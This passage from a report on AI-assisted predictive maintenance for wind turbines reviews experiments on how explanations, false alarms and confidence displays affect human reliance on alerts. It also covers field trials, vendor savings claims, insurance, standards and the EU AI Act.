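| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
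| Correct model outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong model outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). It did not slow either group down. Workers took about 5 seconds per image and radiologists about 10.

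The model's own scores imply that it misjudged only five images in each task. Factory workers with the heatmap overruled 96.9% of these errors, compared with 86.4% for those with only the score, a difference of about half an image per worker. The difference in under-reliance was much larger. Workers with only the score wrongly overruled the model on about 13 of the 195 images it had judged correctly, compared with about 3 for workers with the heatmap.

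The radiologists agreed with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. They still did better overall, because the model was correct on 45 of the 50 X-rays. The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, on about 10 of the 43 healthy X-rays instead of 14.

Getting analysts to agree with alerts more often would be less useful for turbines if most of the alerts are false. Suppose an explanation raised analysts' acceptance of true alarms by 9.7 percentage points and of false alarms by 6.9, as the heatmap did for radiologists' acceptance of correct and wrong outputs. At a precision of 8%, analysts would accept about eight extra false alarms for each extra true one. With the invented brake pad costs used earlier, the operator breaks even at nine false alarms per true one, so the explanation would save very little money.

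### Maintenance and control-room tasks

*AI-assistance for predictive maintenance of renewable energy systems* (2021) tested how help from a model affected inspections of turbine bearings, but it did not test explanations. Working both with and without the model, 54 inspectors looked for bearing faults in 2,301 images from 138 turbines, taken with an endoscope, a small camera that reaches inside the machine. The model's help improved specificity, the share of sound bearings that inspectors correctly passed, by 24.6% for generalists and 4.7% for specialists. Time efficiency improved by 25.3% and 6.4%, respectively.

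These inspectors judged pictures of the part itself, so the result applies to a later step than Iberdrola's alerts. By the time there is an endoscope image of a bearing, the operator has already paid for the inspection. Higher specificity also means fewer unnecessary repairs, but it doesn't mean that inspectors find more faults.

The experiment closest to the brake pad interface gave a much less encouraging result. In *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G. (2021) asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge whether a valve, pump or cooler was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. A decision aid suggested an answer each time and was wrong in 8 of 48 cases. In separate blocks, the students saw its suggestions with no reasons, with the weights of the five main features, with a set of if-then rules, or with both weights and rules.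 None of the displays had a significant effect on correct judgements, trust, workload or response time.

The displays also had no significant effect on how often students rejected the aid's wrong answers. With feature weights, the odds of rejecting one were 1.43 times as high as without reasons, but the 95% confidence interval was roughly 0.6 to 3.4. The interval is wide enough to include moderate harm or a large benefit because each student saw only two wrong answers per display. In half of the wrong cases, the aid had used a feature it should have ignored, much as the brake pad classifier used the maximum wind direction. The students had also learned to work out the right answer from the sensor graphs, so they needed the explanation less than an analyst would.

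A list of likely causes can slow people down. In *Evaluating Technicians' Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (Shin, Rothrock and Prabhu, 2024), students repaired a circuit modelled on part of a machine tool. Fifteen used a fault tree, which leads through the possible causes in a fixed order, and took an average of 477 seconds. Another 15 used a system that gave each component a probability of failure, and took an average of 563 seconds. The probabilities were random values arranged so that both groups should need eight checks. The experiment therefore measured the effect of using the list without any time that accurate predictions might save. Shin and colleagues estimate that showing only two options would save 8.4 seconds.

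Advice can also draw attention away from the machine. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without recommendations in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The 47 participants each handled three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. Those with recommendations reacted faster, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But they recovered the plant about as successfully as the others, and they scored lower on overall performance.

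They also had lower situation awareness, a poorer grasp of what the plant was doing. (The abstract reports an increase, but the comparison of the two groups shows a decrease.) Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the recommendations than at the written procedures. The analysis is exploratory, so these differences are tentative. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), from the same team, describes a similar trade-off and warns that operators may become overly dependent on the system's guidance. A monitoring analyst could similarly rely on the explanation interface and skip the work orders.

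### When most alarms are false

People often stop responding to a system that keeps raising false alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured it in 138 undergraduates doing a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25, 50 or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered either all of them or none.

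Matching is a poor policy, although it seems reasonable. With the invented brake pad costs, inspecting saves money on average whenever the risk of failure is above 10%. If a quarter of alerts were true, the operator should therefore respond to all of them, and responding to a random quarter would give up three-quarters of the savings. At a precision of 8%, the invented fleet has about 11 true alarms a year, and people who matched would respond to about one of them.

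Experiments by Getty and colleagues in 1995 and by Wickens and Colcombe in 2007 also found that people responded more slowly after repeated false alarms. A delay of a few seconds doesn't matter for a brake pad that wears over weeks, but an analyst who leaves alerts until the end of the month could lose most of the lead time.

Unlike the students in Bliss's experiments, turbine analysts can look at other records. In later laboratory experiments, the cry-wolf effect was much smaller when participants could check whether an alarm was valid, regardless of how much effort the check took. Their workload from other tasks still affected how they responded. This suggests that an operator should worry less about precision alone and more about how many alerts an analyst has time to check properly.

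Recent evidence from hospitals is consistent with these findings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians who work with AI, found better results with AI than without it in 76 of 87 comparisons. But when systems raised frequent false alarms, studies reported that clinicians had more to review and performed worse.

Researchers sometimes cite 70% as the reliability below which automation stops being worthwhile. The figure comes from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 meta-analysis of 22 studies, which found that people performed better with more reliable automation, and that below 70% they needed disproportionate effort to make up for its errors. This threshold doesn't transfer to rare failures. In the invented fleet, for example, the model is right about 99% of turbines each month, but 92% of its alerts are false.

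### Trusting the silence

The absence of an alert is also informative. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* summarises an analysis by Meyer, who called people's response to an alarm "compliance" and their trust that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm "reliance". In principle, compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on how often a component without an alert is healthy. In the invented fleet, analysts should be sceptical of each alert but confident about turbines without one, because fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those fail in a month.

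People's compliance and reliance are not entirely separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. In work published in 2007, they found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. False alarms can therefore make people distrust the system even when it is silent, although they are not evidence that it misses problems. But in a mine-detection task where participants got advice from both a person and a machine, the machine's false alarm rate did not change their trust in it.

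Missed failures should affect turbine analysts' habits less because analysts rarely see them, which is worrying. Iberdrola's fleet has one brake pad failure a month, so a model that misses one in ten would miss about one a year. The two analysts in the MIT trial already paid little attention to turbines without a predicted failure, and one miss a year would give them little reason to change.

### When explanations help people reject errors

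There is no consensus on which explanations, if any, help people reach their goals, according to *Human-AI Interaction*, a University of Toronto page about Jamieson's research. The experiments suggest some reasons for the mixed results.

The most convincing explanation for over-reliance is that checking takes time and effort. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) summarises five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people choose to over-rely on a model when checking its answer would take more time and effort than the risk of accepting a wrong one justifies. Suppose an analyst thinks that 10% of a model's alerts are false and that a wasted inspection costs €3,000. A check that catches every false alarm is then worth up to €300 of work per alert. If the analyst thinks 92% are false, it is worth up to €2,760.

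This fits the factory result. A heatmap shows the worker where to look, and a missing component is obvious there, so the worker can reject a wrong score in a second or two. Rajabiyazdi's students, by contrast, still had to read the sensor graphs and calculate the answer to know whether a list of weights was sensible. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* reports that visual explanations led to more adequate trust and more correct decisions in a series of studies on identifying mushrooms. A mushroom hunter can likewise compare the explanation with the mushroom.

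X-rays are also pictures, but the radiologists overruled fewer of the model's errors when they had heatmaps. A faint shadow in a highlighted area may remain ambiguous even to a specialist. An explanation therefore has to lead people to evidence that settles whether the model is right, and highlighting an area doesn't always do that.

People also have to read an explanation for it to help them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised to find that many participants in an online study spent little time on the explanations (*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*). An analyst who may have to justify sending a crew up a tower has more reason to read carefully than participants who have little to lose from a bad decision. But an analyst with a hundred alerts might skim the explanations just as quickly.

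Expertise seems to matter less than one might expect. When Senoner and colleagues gave the factory task to people recruited online, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the workers. In the bearing experiment, specialists gained less from the model than generalists, perhaps because they needed less help. Experts and novices may also want similar displays. Heinrich, Janiesch and colleagues (2025) found in *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems* that both groups strongly preferred visual explanations for machine prognostics to explanations of a model's structure, while people with moderate expertise valued both kinds. That study measured preferences, however, and Rajabiyazdi's results show that a sensible-looking display may not improve decisions.

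The effect of an explanation also depends on whether the person or the model is better at the task. In the factory, the model alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, much higher than that of workers who saw only its score, so an explanation that persuaded them to agree with it was usually helpful. Even so, 73% of the workers with heatmaps outperformed the model. The radiologists found 90% of lesions and their model only 71%, so agreeing with the model when it detected no lesion could have been dangerous. For brake pads, it would help to know how well analysts do with maintenance records alone before encouraging them to trust the classifier.

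The effect of time pressure is harder to judge. The factory workers had about 10 seconds per image and still benefited from the explanations, but Senoner and colleagues didn't vary the limit. Their result shows that a quick explanation can help under time pressure, but it doesn't show whether more time would make a complicated one helpful.

A contrastive explanation addresses the answer that a person would probably have given. For example, if an analyst would probably blame hot brake oil on the weather, the explanation could point out that the oil in neighbouring turbines stayed cool. In an experiment with 628 people, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that such explanations improved people's decision-making skills more than explanations that only justified the model's choice. This could help analysts, who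 also have to judge turbines that the model doesn't flag.

The other approach is to show people where the model goes wrong. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested this by having participants debug a system, and the results did not support its hypotheses. The paper warns that drawing attention to weaknesses may anchor people on them and lead them to rely on the system too little. A warning about missing pad-thickness sensors, like the one on the illustrative alert screen, could have the same effect if it appeared on every alert.

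### Showing confidence and uncertainty

Iberdrola's analysts asked for a measure of uncertainty, but there is little evidence that adding one would improve their decisions. The factory workers without heatmaps already had a numerical score, and they still overruled the model on 6.5% of the images it had judged correctly. When health professionals used a prototype system to diagnose fictional patients, its stated confidence only slightly affected their trust and reliance. Fuller explanations increased their trust but also led to over-reliance, while less detailed ones made them question the system. The healthcare review likewise found both positive and negative effects among 53 studies on explanations or the communication of uncertainty.

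A confidence figure can help only if it is well calibrated. A range such as 3 to 31% conveys the uncertainty better than a single number, but it may leave an analyst unsure what to do. The experiments in this section don't show whether engineers would respond to such a range by waiting, gathering more data or ignoring the alert.

### From the laboratory to the turbine

The cry-wolf effect probably applies to turbine alerts too, since it depends on people's experience of false alarms and turbine models are likely to produce many. It may develop differently, because Bliss's students met many alarms in a short time, while an analyst may wait weeks for an outcome or never hear of one. At a precision of 8%, there is a 43% chance that the first ten alerts are all false. An analyst could easily give up on a useful model after such a start, or keep trusting a poor one after an early success. These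 misjudgments are more likely when a repair prevents a failure and nobody tells the analyst that the pad was worn.

The gains from heatmaps carry over less well to turbine alerts. An analyst can check whether the hydraulic oil was really hot or a sensor was broken, but can't see the pad. Feature contributions can therefore help analysts reject alerts caused by bad data, but help much less when the readings are real and have a harmless cause. Defects were also far more common in the experiments. In both of Senoner's tasks, 14% of images showed a defect or lesion, compared with 0.1% of turbines in a month in the invented fleet.

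Having days to decide should make careful checking easier, and it removes most of the value of the faster responses seen in the control room. But the checking may still not happen, because an analyst may assume that the maintenance engineer will look more closely while the engineer assumes that the analyst already has. The experiments above mostly tested people working alone, so they can't show how often this happens. Heinrich and colleagues cite work by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice to groups did not bring the same gains as advice to individuals, which is a reason not to assume that every team involved in a decision would repeat a gain measured in the laboratory.

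Researchers could test this chain without waiting for new failures by giving analyst-engineer pairs past alerts for which technicians had measured the pads, and showing feature contributions to only some of the pairs. To detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of false alarms rejected, they would need about 170 decisions on false alarms in each group. With 20 false alarms per pair, each group would need at least nine pairs, and more in practice because decisions by the same pair tend to be similar.

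## Evidence from operating wind farms

To find out whether alerts improve maintenance, an operator has to act on them at a working wind farm and record what technicians find, including failures that came without an alert. Few published accounts describe this. The most complete is of a 2017 trial on 150 turbines in Italy and Romania, but local operators reported back on fewer than half of the alerts.

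### A year of live alerts on 150 turbines

The system in this trial monitored gearboxes, generator bearings and main bearings at six wind farms, with turbines from four manufacturers. Gigoni, Betti and colleagues (2019), in *A Scalable Predictive Maintenance Model for Detecting Wind Turbine Component Failures*, describe it as an autoencoder trained on healthy SCADA data, followed by a statistic called Hotelling's T². This measures how unusual a set of values is when taken together:

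T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the current set of values, m is their average in healthy operation, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each value varies and how the values vary together. Suppose two bearing temperatures usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, T² is about 4. If only one is and the other is at its average, T² is about 21, because that combination is much rarer. The system converts these distances into a health indicator that stays near 1 for a healthy component, and it issues warnings at three levels of severity as the indicator falls.

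Gigoni and colleagues tuned the system on 12 faults from 2015 and 2016, then ran it live throughout 2017. It raised 25 alerts: 15 about gearboxes, 8 about generators and 2 about main bearings. That is roughly one every two weeks for the whole fleet, few enough for someone to investigate each one.

The operators responded to "almost one half" of the alerts and confirmed more than 90% of those. This most likely means 12 replies and 11 confirmed problems. On those numbers, the precision was between 44%, if all 13 unanswered alerts were false, and 96%, if they were all real. Operators may be more likely to reply when technicians have found something, in which case the 90% figure overstates the precision.

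The alerts were also unevenly spread. One farm with 35 turbines had ten gearbox alerts, while another with nine turbines had no alerts. If the ten alerts had a common cause, such as a cooling system that clogs easily on that type of turbine, they provide an amount of evidence closer to one successful detection than to ten.

Gigoni and colleagues describe a gearbox in Romania for which the system gave its first warning on 1 July 2017, after a bearing had passed 80 °C, a temperature it had rarely reached the year before. The most severe warning followed on 14 August, when the bearing was at about 90 °C. The operators traced the heat to dirt in the gearbox's cooling system and scheduled maintenance for the end of September. The gearbox was back in full operation from 2 October.

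This result is useful because the alert led to a specific repair. But a simple alarm at 80 °C might have flagged the same gearbox on about the same day, and nobody knows whether the gearbox would have failed without the repair. Several other confirmed problems were similar, including a broken fan and poor heat dissipation after technicians replaced the grease in generator bearings. A "true" alert in this trial therefore meant that something was wrong, but not necessarily that a major component was about to break.

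Gigoni and colleagues report that operators acted two weeks to two months earlier than they would have under their usual maintenance, but the researchers had no comparison group of turbines without the system. They do not report savings or how many failures the system missed. Two of the researchers worked for i-EM, an Italian company, and they present the system as a service that new wind farms can adopt quickly, so they had an interest in a good result.

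### Missed failures

An earlier blind test by Wilkinson and colleagues, which did count missed failures, ran a normal-behaviour model on 472 turbine-years of SCADA data. The model detected 24 of 36 failures, between one month and two years ahead, and raised three false alarms. Its precision was 89% and its recall was 67%, with a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 50 to 80%. Coronado and Fischer (2015), who summarise the results in *Condition Monitoring of Wind Turbines*, considered the detection rate too low for an operator to rely on SCADA data alone.

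The data were historical, so nobody had to act on the alerts, but they give a rough idea of what is missing from the Italian and Romanian trial. At the same failure rate, 150 turbines would have about 11 failures a year, and a system with the same recall would miss about four of them. An operator would want to know about those four before cutting back on routine inspections.

Coronado and Fischer also surveyed six operators with more than 2,600 monitored turbines and systems from nine suppliers. Five of the six said they used monitoring to reduce the risk of severe damage or excessive repair costs. Three said it was standard equipment on the turbines they bought, so a large number of installed systems is weak evidence that operators find them valuable. Coronado and Fischer list false alarms and missed faults among the remaining problems, and describe judgements of how serious a fault is as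 "purely subjective". The survey dates from 2014 and mostly reflects experience with dedicated monitoring equipment, not newer machine-learning models.

More recently, an operator asked for the best failure prediction method from Chesterman's work on gearboxes and generators, and Chesterman reports that the method now runs periodically on a working wind farm. The request suggests that the operator expects useful alerts, but it doesn't show how many alerts have been correct.

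### Savings claims

Companies that sell monitoring systems report much larger benefits. Software from ONYX Insight, a British company that analyses turbine data, had saved the industry more than $340 million and was in use on more than 20,000 turbines, according to Renewable Energy Magazine's *Onyx Insight marks 10 years of maximising turbine efficiency* (2024). The savings come to about $17,000 per turbine, less than the cost of a single major repair, so the total is not implausible, but it depends entirely on assumptions about what would have happened without the software.

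Counting every confirmed alert as an avoided failure can greatly overstate savings. In a hypothetical example, a supplier values each avoided gearbox failure at €200,000 and reports savings of €2.2 million from 11 confirmed alerts. If only two of those gearboxes would have failed without intervention, the benefit is €400,000. Investigating 25 alerts at €3,000 each reduces that to €325,000, before the cost of the repairs and the monitoring service.

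To make such a claim checkable, a supplier would have to publish:

- every alert in a fixed period, including those that nobody followed up
- what technicians found after each alert
- every failure that happened without an alert
- the failures and costs of similar turbines without the system over the same period
- the rules for deciding how much an early repair had saved

The hardest part of evaluating a monitoring system is finding a fair comparison, because operators often install monitoring at the same time as they change suppliers, crews or inspection schedules. An operator with several similar wind farms could introduce the system at a few of them each year, in random order, and compare them with the farms that don't have it yet.

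For newer products, there may be only estimates of savings. When ONYX launched ecoBLADE, a system with two accelerometers in each blade, in April 2026, it estimated that early detection could cut costs by a factor of 10 to 100 (Power Technology, *ONYX Insight unveils ecoBLADE to drive down wind farm O&M costs*, 2026). That ratio may be right for a single crack repaired in time, but it can't apply to a whole fleet, because the operator pays to monitor every blade and most would not have failed.

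One blade inspection case does compare software with manual methods. The energy company Boralex used software from SkyVisor, a supplier of inspection systems, to analyse 49 inspections with 742 defects. The trade magazine Windtech International reports that the software found 60 more critical defects than manual methods did, classified defects with 95% accuracy, and cut the average time per turbine from 22 minutes to 8.6. The time saved is only about 11 hours over the 49 inspections, so the extra defects matter far more, provided they are real. Someone would have to examine the blades up close to confirm them, and also count any critical defects that people found and the software missed. The software also detects damage that is already visible, which is easier than predicting a failure from temperatures.

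Kestel and colleagues list several reasons why operators don't publish the records that would settle such questions. Operators fear helping competitors and creating new cybersecurity risks, and they are unsure what data a project needs and what the owner gets in return. Kestel and colleagues suggest anonymising the data and forming consortia whose members share records. They also write that the industry has not widely adopted prognostics, the prediction of how long a damaged part will last, although it is what most users want. Field results on failure prediction are therefore scarce partly because it is not widely used.

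### How alerts reach the people who act on them

Most maintenance planning still starts with alarms simpler than machine-learning alerts. *SafeLLM* (2024), a case study on monitoring the safety of language models used in wind maintenance, reports that offshore planning is based on SCADA alarms, which flag faults as they occur, and routine inspections by drones and rope teams. Some of these alarms switch on and off repeatedly, which engineers call chattering, and can overload the people who read them. Machine-learning alerts give those people more to read unless someone removes older alarms.

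All six operators in Coronado and Fischer's survey used external monitoring centres to evaluate their data, and three also had their own staff do it. At Iberdrola, the company's own analysts screen the data first. Specialists at an external centre see faults from many fleets, which helps with rare failures, but they may not know that a crew adjusted a particular brake last week.

The number of anomaly scores grows quickly with the number of signals monitored. In *Scalable SCADA-driven failure prediction for offshore wind turbines using autoencoder-based NBM*, Vervlimmeren, Chesterman and colleagues (2025) modelled 16 signals per turbine at a large offshore wind farm, which produced more than 320 series of hourly anomaly scores, or at least 7,680 scores a day. Their filter compares each turbine's scores with the fleet median and discards those that stay close to it. On four years of past data,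 it removed up to 65% of the scores without reducing their predictive power. Even with a 65% reduction, about 2,700 scores a day would remain, so an analyst would still need thresholds and summaries. Like other comparisons with the fleet median, the filter could miss a defect that most of the turbines share.

In PES Wind's *ONYX Insight making blade data actionable with digital case management*, ONYX staff describe a commercial platform that links monitoring alarms to case files and field inspections, so that users can follow a fault through its whole history. ONYX has since launched another monitoring platform, Cortex (Windtech International, *Onyx Insight launches Cortex platform for wind turbine monitoring*). Linking alarms to inspection results could improve monitoring more than a slightly better model would. If technicians record what they find in the same case file, the operator can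 calculate the precision of its alerts and use the findings to retrain the model. The Italian and Romanian trial lacked this information for about half of its alerts.

Makers of monitoring software often mention explanations and human review, but in general terms. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Smarter Wind Farm Operations*, by the software company ML6, describes a platform that uses "explainable machine learning" to monitor hundreds of turbines for a European energy producer. "Explainable" could mean that the platform provides a ranked list of sensors, a chart or a sentence, and these would help an analyst to very different degrees. A buyer could ask to see the explanations for ten past false alarms and check whether they would have helped anyone reject the alarms.

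Language models are moving from answering questions to doing parts of the work. After a utility conference in early 2026, Microsoft's *DTECH 2026* (2026) described growing interest among utilities in agents, AI systems that handle several steps of a task, from planning to field work. Microsoft writes that human oversight "remains foundational" and that experts should provide it. This applies to utilities in general, and how well the oversight works depends on what the person reviewing the agent's output sees.

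Suppose an agent receives a brake pad alert, reads the maintenance records and drafts a work order for an inspection. The engineer then only has to approve the draft instead of deciding whether an inspection is needed, and approving takes less effort than objecting. If the agent has misread a note about replaced pads, the engineer will notice only by opening the note. The draft should therefore quote the records it relies on and include the option of doing nothing.

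### What a wrong decision costs

Individual false alerts are often cheap. ONYX estimated in 2020 that a 100 MW wind farm has about 200 of them a year, costing around £160,000 in labour, transport and lost production (Energy Global, *ONYX InSight*). That is £800 each, which suggests that staff dismiss many of them without a special trip. If the turbines were 2 MW each, every turbine would average four false alerts a year. The Italian and Romanian trial had at most 14 false alerts on 283 MW, or about five per 100 MW. The two figures probably count different kinds of alert, and ONYX sells a way to reduce false alerts, so neither figure is a reliable forecast for another operator.

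Bruce Hall, then the chief executive of ONYX, pointed to a second problem with false alerts. Operators who waste time on them lose confidence in data analysis and sometimes give it up, in which case they would also stop receiving the true alerts.

Technicians usually have to stop a turbine before they inspect its machinery. Many countries don't allow people into the nacelle during operation, and access is "difficult and potentially dangerous", according to the International Organization for Standardization's guideline *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of wind turbines* (2026). An inspection prompted by a false alert therefore puts technicians at risk and loses some production, even if it takes less than an hour.

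Stopping a turbine as a precaution can cost more than inspecting it. If an inspection costs €3,000 and a stopped turbine loses €1,500 a day, waiting a week for a crew costs €10,500, over three times as much as the inspection. Stopping may still be right for a suspected brake fault, because a pad that can't hold the rotor endangers the next crew. For a gearbox that runs slightly warm, reducing the power for a few days may be enough.

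Replacing a healthy part wastes money, and the work can cause new faults. In the 2017 trial, for example, generator bearings ran hot after technicians had replaced their grease. An unnecessary replacement can also look like a success. If nobody measures the old brake pads, the records show an alert, a replacement and no failure, as they would if the alert had been right.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real fault. In one of the past cases that Gigoni and colleagues used for tuning, operators noticed a generator bearing problem on 26 June 2016, and the turbine then stood still for 36 days, losing €54,000 in production at €1,500 a day. When the researchers later ran their system on the old data, it gave its first warning on 26 April. An operator who ignored that warning would have lost two months in which to order parts and book a crew. But warnings at the first of the three levels are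 the most likely to be false, so the sensible response in April would have been to look at more data rather than send for a crane.

### Insurance and warranties

Insurers are also interested in this data. On 15 July 2026, the British insurer Aviva and ONYX announced a pilot that gives Aviva's customers access to ONYX's monitoring systems. ONYX's models draw on 15 years of records from more than 32,000 turbines in 45 countries, according to Compare the Cloud's *Aviva and ONYX Insight bring AI fault detection to wind turbine insurance* (2026). Aviva says in *Helping manage wind turbine insurance risks and extend asset life* that operators without reliable data may have to rely on repairs after failure, and that the pilot aims to reduce downtime.

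ONYX says it can flag problems up to two years before a loss, but gives no figures on false alarms or missed failures with this claim. A two-year warning also serves a different purpose from a 30-day brake pad prediction. It could help an operator budget for a new gearbox, but it would rarely justify sending someone up the tower this month.

Better information makes it easier for the insurer to price cover for wind farms. Chris Andrews, who heads the Aviva unit involved, named ageing turbines and serial defects as the immediate reasons for wider monitoring. Records from other fleets would help with serial defects, because a defect that affects every turbine at one site may still stand out when those turbines are compared with thousands of others.

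Sharing alerts with an insurer could also change how operators respond to them. Each alert is a dated record that the owner was warned. If an analyst dismisses a 12% risk and the brake then fails, the insurer could argue that the owner neglected a known fault, even though a 12% risk means the part will probably be fine. Operators might then inspect after every alert to protect their cover, and pay for the false alarms themselves. A contract could prevent this by defining which alerts require action, how quickly, and who pays for the inspection.

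The same record could be useful in a warranty claim. If a bearing starts to run hot a month before the warranty ends, the owner can use the data to argue that the fault began under warranty. The manufacturer could reply that the temperature was within its limits and that a statistical anomaly is not a defect. The original readings would then carry more weight than the model's score, and an inspection report would carry more weight than either.

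### Standards and certification

ISO 16079-1, a voluntary guideline, is the standard that most directly addresses condition monitoring for wind turbines. Only one clause, less than a page long, covers automatic decision support and AI. According to a summary that accompanies the standard, it mentions the current limitations of these tools and the continued need for human expertise. The second edition appeared in June 2026, but the changes from the 2017 edition are mainly editorial, so its advice on AI may not reflect recent models.

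ISO asks for reliable alarms, triggered only when confidence in the diagnosis and prognosis is high. It defines an alarm as a message about an anomaly that requires corrective action, which is closer to an urgent alert from an Iberdrola analyst than to a classifier's output. This definition partly explains the apparent conflict with the cost calculation for brake pads, in which a 10% risk was enough to justify an inspection. A model could still put a turbine with a 12% risk on an analyst's list without breaking the guideline, provided the entry was not labelled an alarm.

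A brake pad model fits the guideline poorly in other ways. The ISO guideline typically applies to the main bearing, gearbox and generator. It is limited to well-proven methods and may leave out failures whose symptoms are not well documented. It also excludes safety monitoring, so following it would not show that a turbine's brake is safe.

Operators can also ask for certification, which DNV (2016) offers for condition monitoring systems and for the bodies that evaluate their data, under a specification last amended in 2021. The requirements cover how to install a system, interpret and store its measurements, and respond when a value exceeds its limit. Kestel and colleagues explain that the specification includes most of an older guideline from Germanischer Lloyd, a German certification body. Coronado and Fischer report that ten-minute SCADA data were unsuitable for condition monitoring under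 the German guideline, yet most models in this field use these data. Kestel and colleagues expect future standards to take account of machine learning.

The wind industry has not settled on standard practices for blade maintenance, and no regulations require any, according to EPRI's *A White Paper on Wind Turbine Blade Defect and Damage Categorization*. ONYX Insight's *Blade damage* notes that there is also no global standard for grading damage. It describes a process in which an algorithm finds and grades defects in drone images, and a person may then do a spot check. The customer can have the grades reviewed or go straight to repairs.

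Without common grades, an accuracy of 95% means only that the software agreed with 95% of one particular set of labels. Two suppliers could both report 95% and disagree about which blades need repair. *Wind turbine blade damage detection using artificial intelligence (Blade-AI)* describes DNV's planned joint project with the industry to develop a standard way of evaluating such inspections. A Windtech International headline, *Blade Inspection Runs on AI but No Rule Book Exists Yet*, also points out the lack of a standard.

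### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Whether a maintenance model is high-risk depends on how the operator uses it. A classifier that only advises analysts probably falls outside the category, because it does not itself protect people or equipment. The turbine's control system still stops the rotor, and technicians have their own procedures for securing it.

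The model would be much closer to a safety component if the operator let it stop a turbine or prevent a restart. The same might be true if an operator stopped measuring brake pads and relied on the classifier to find worn ones, since a missed failure could then endanger a crew.
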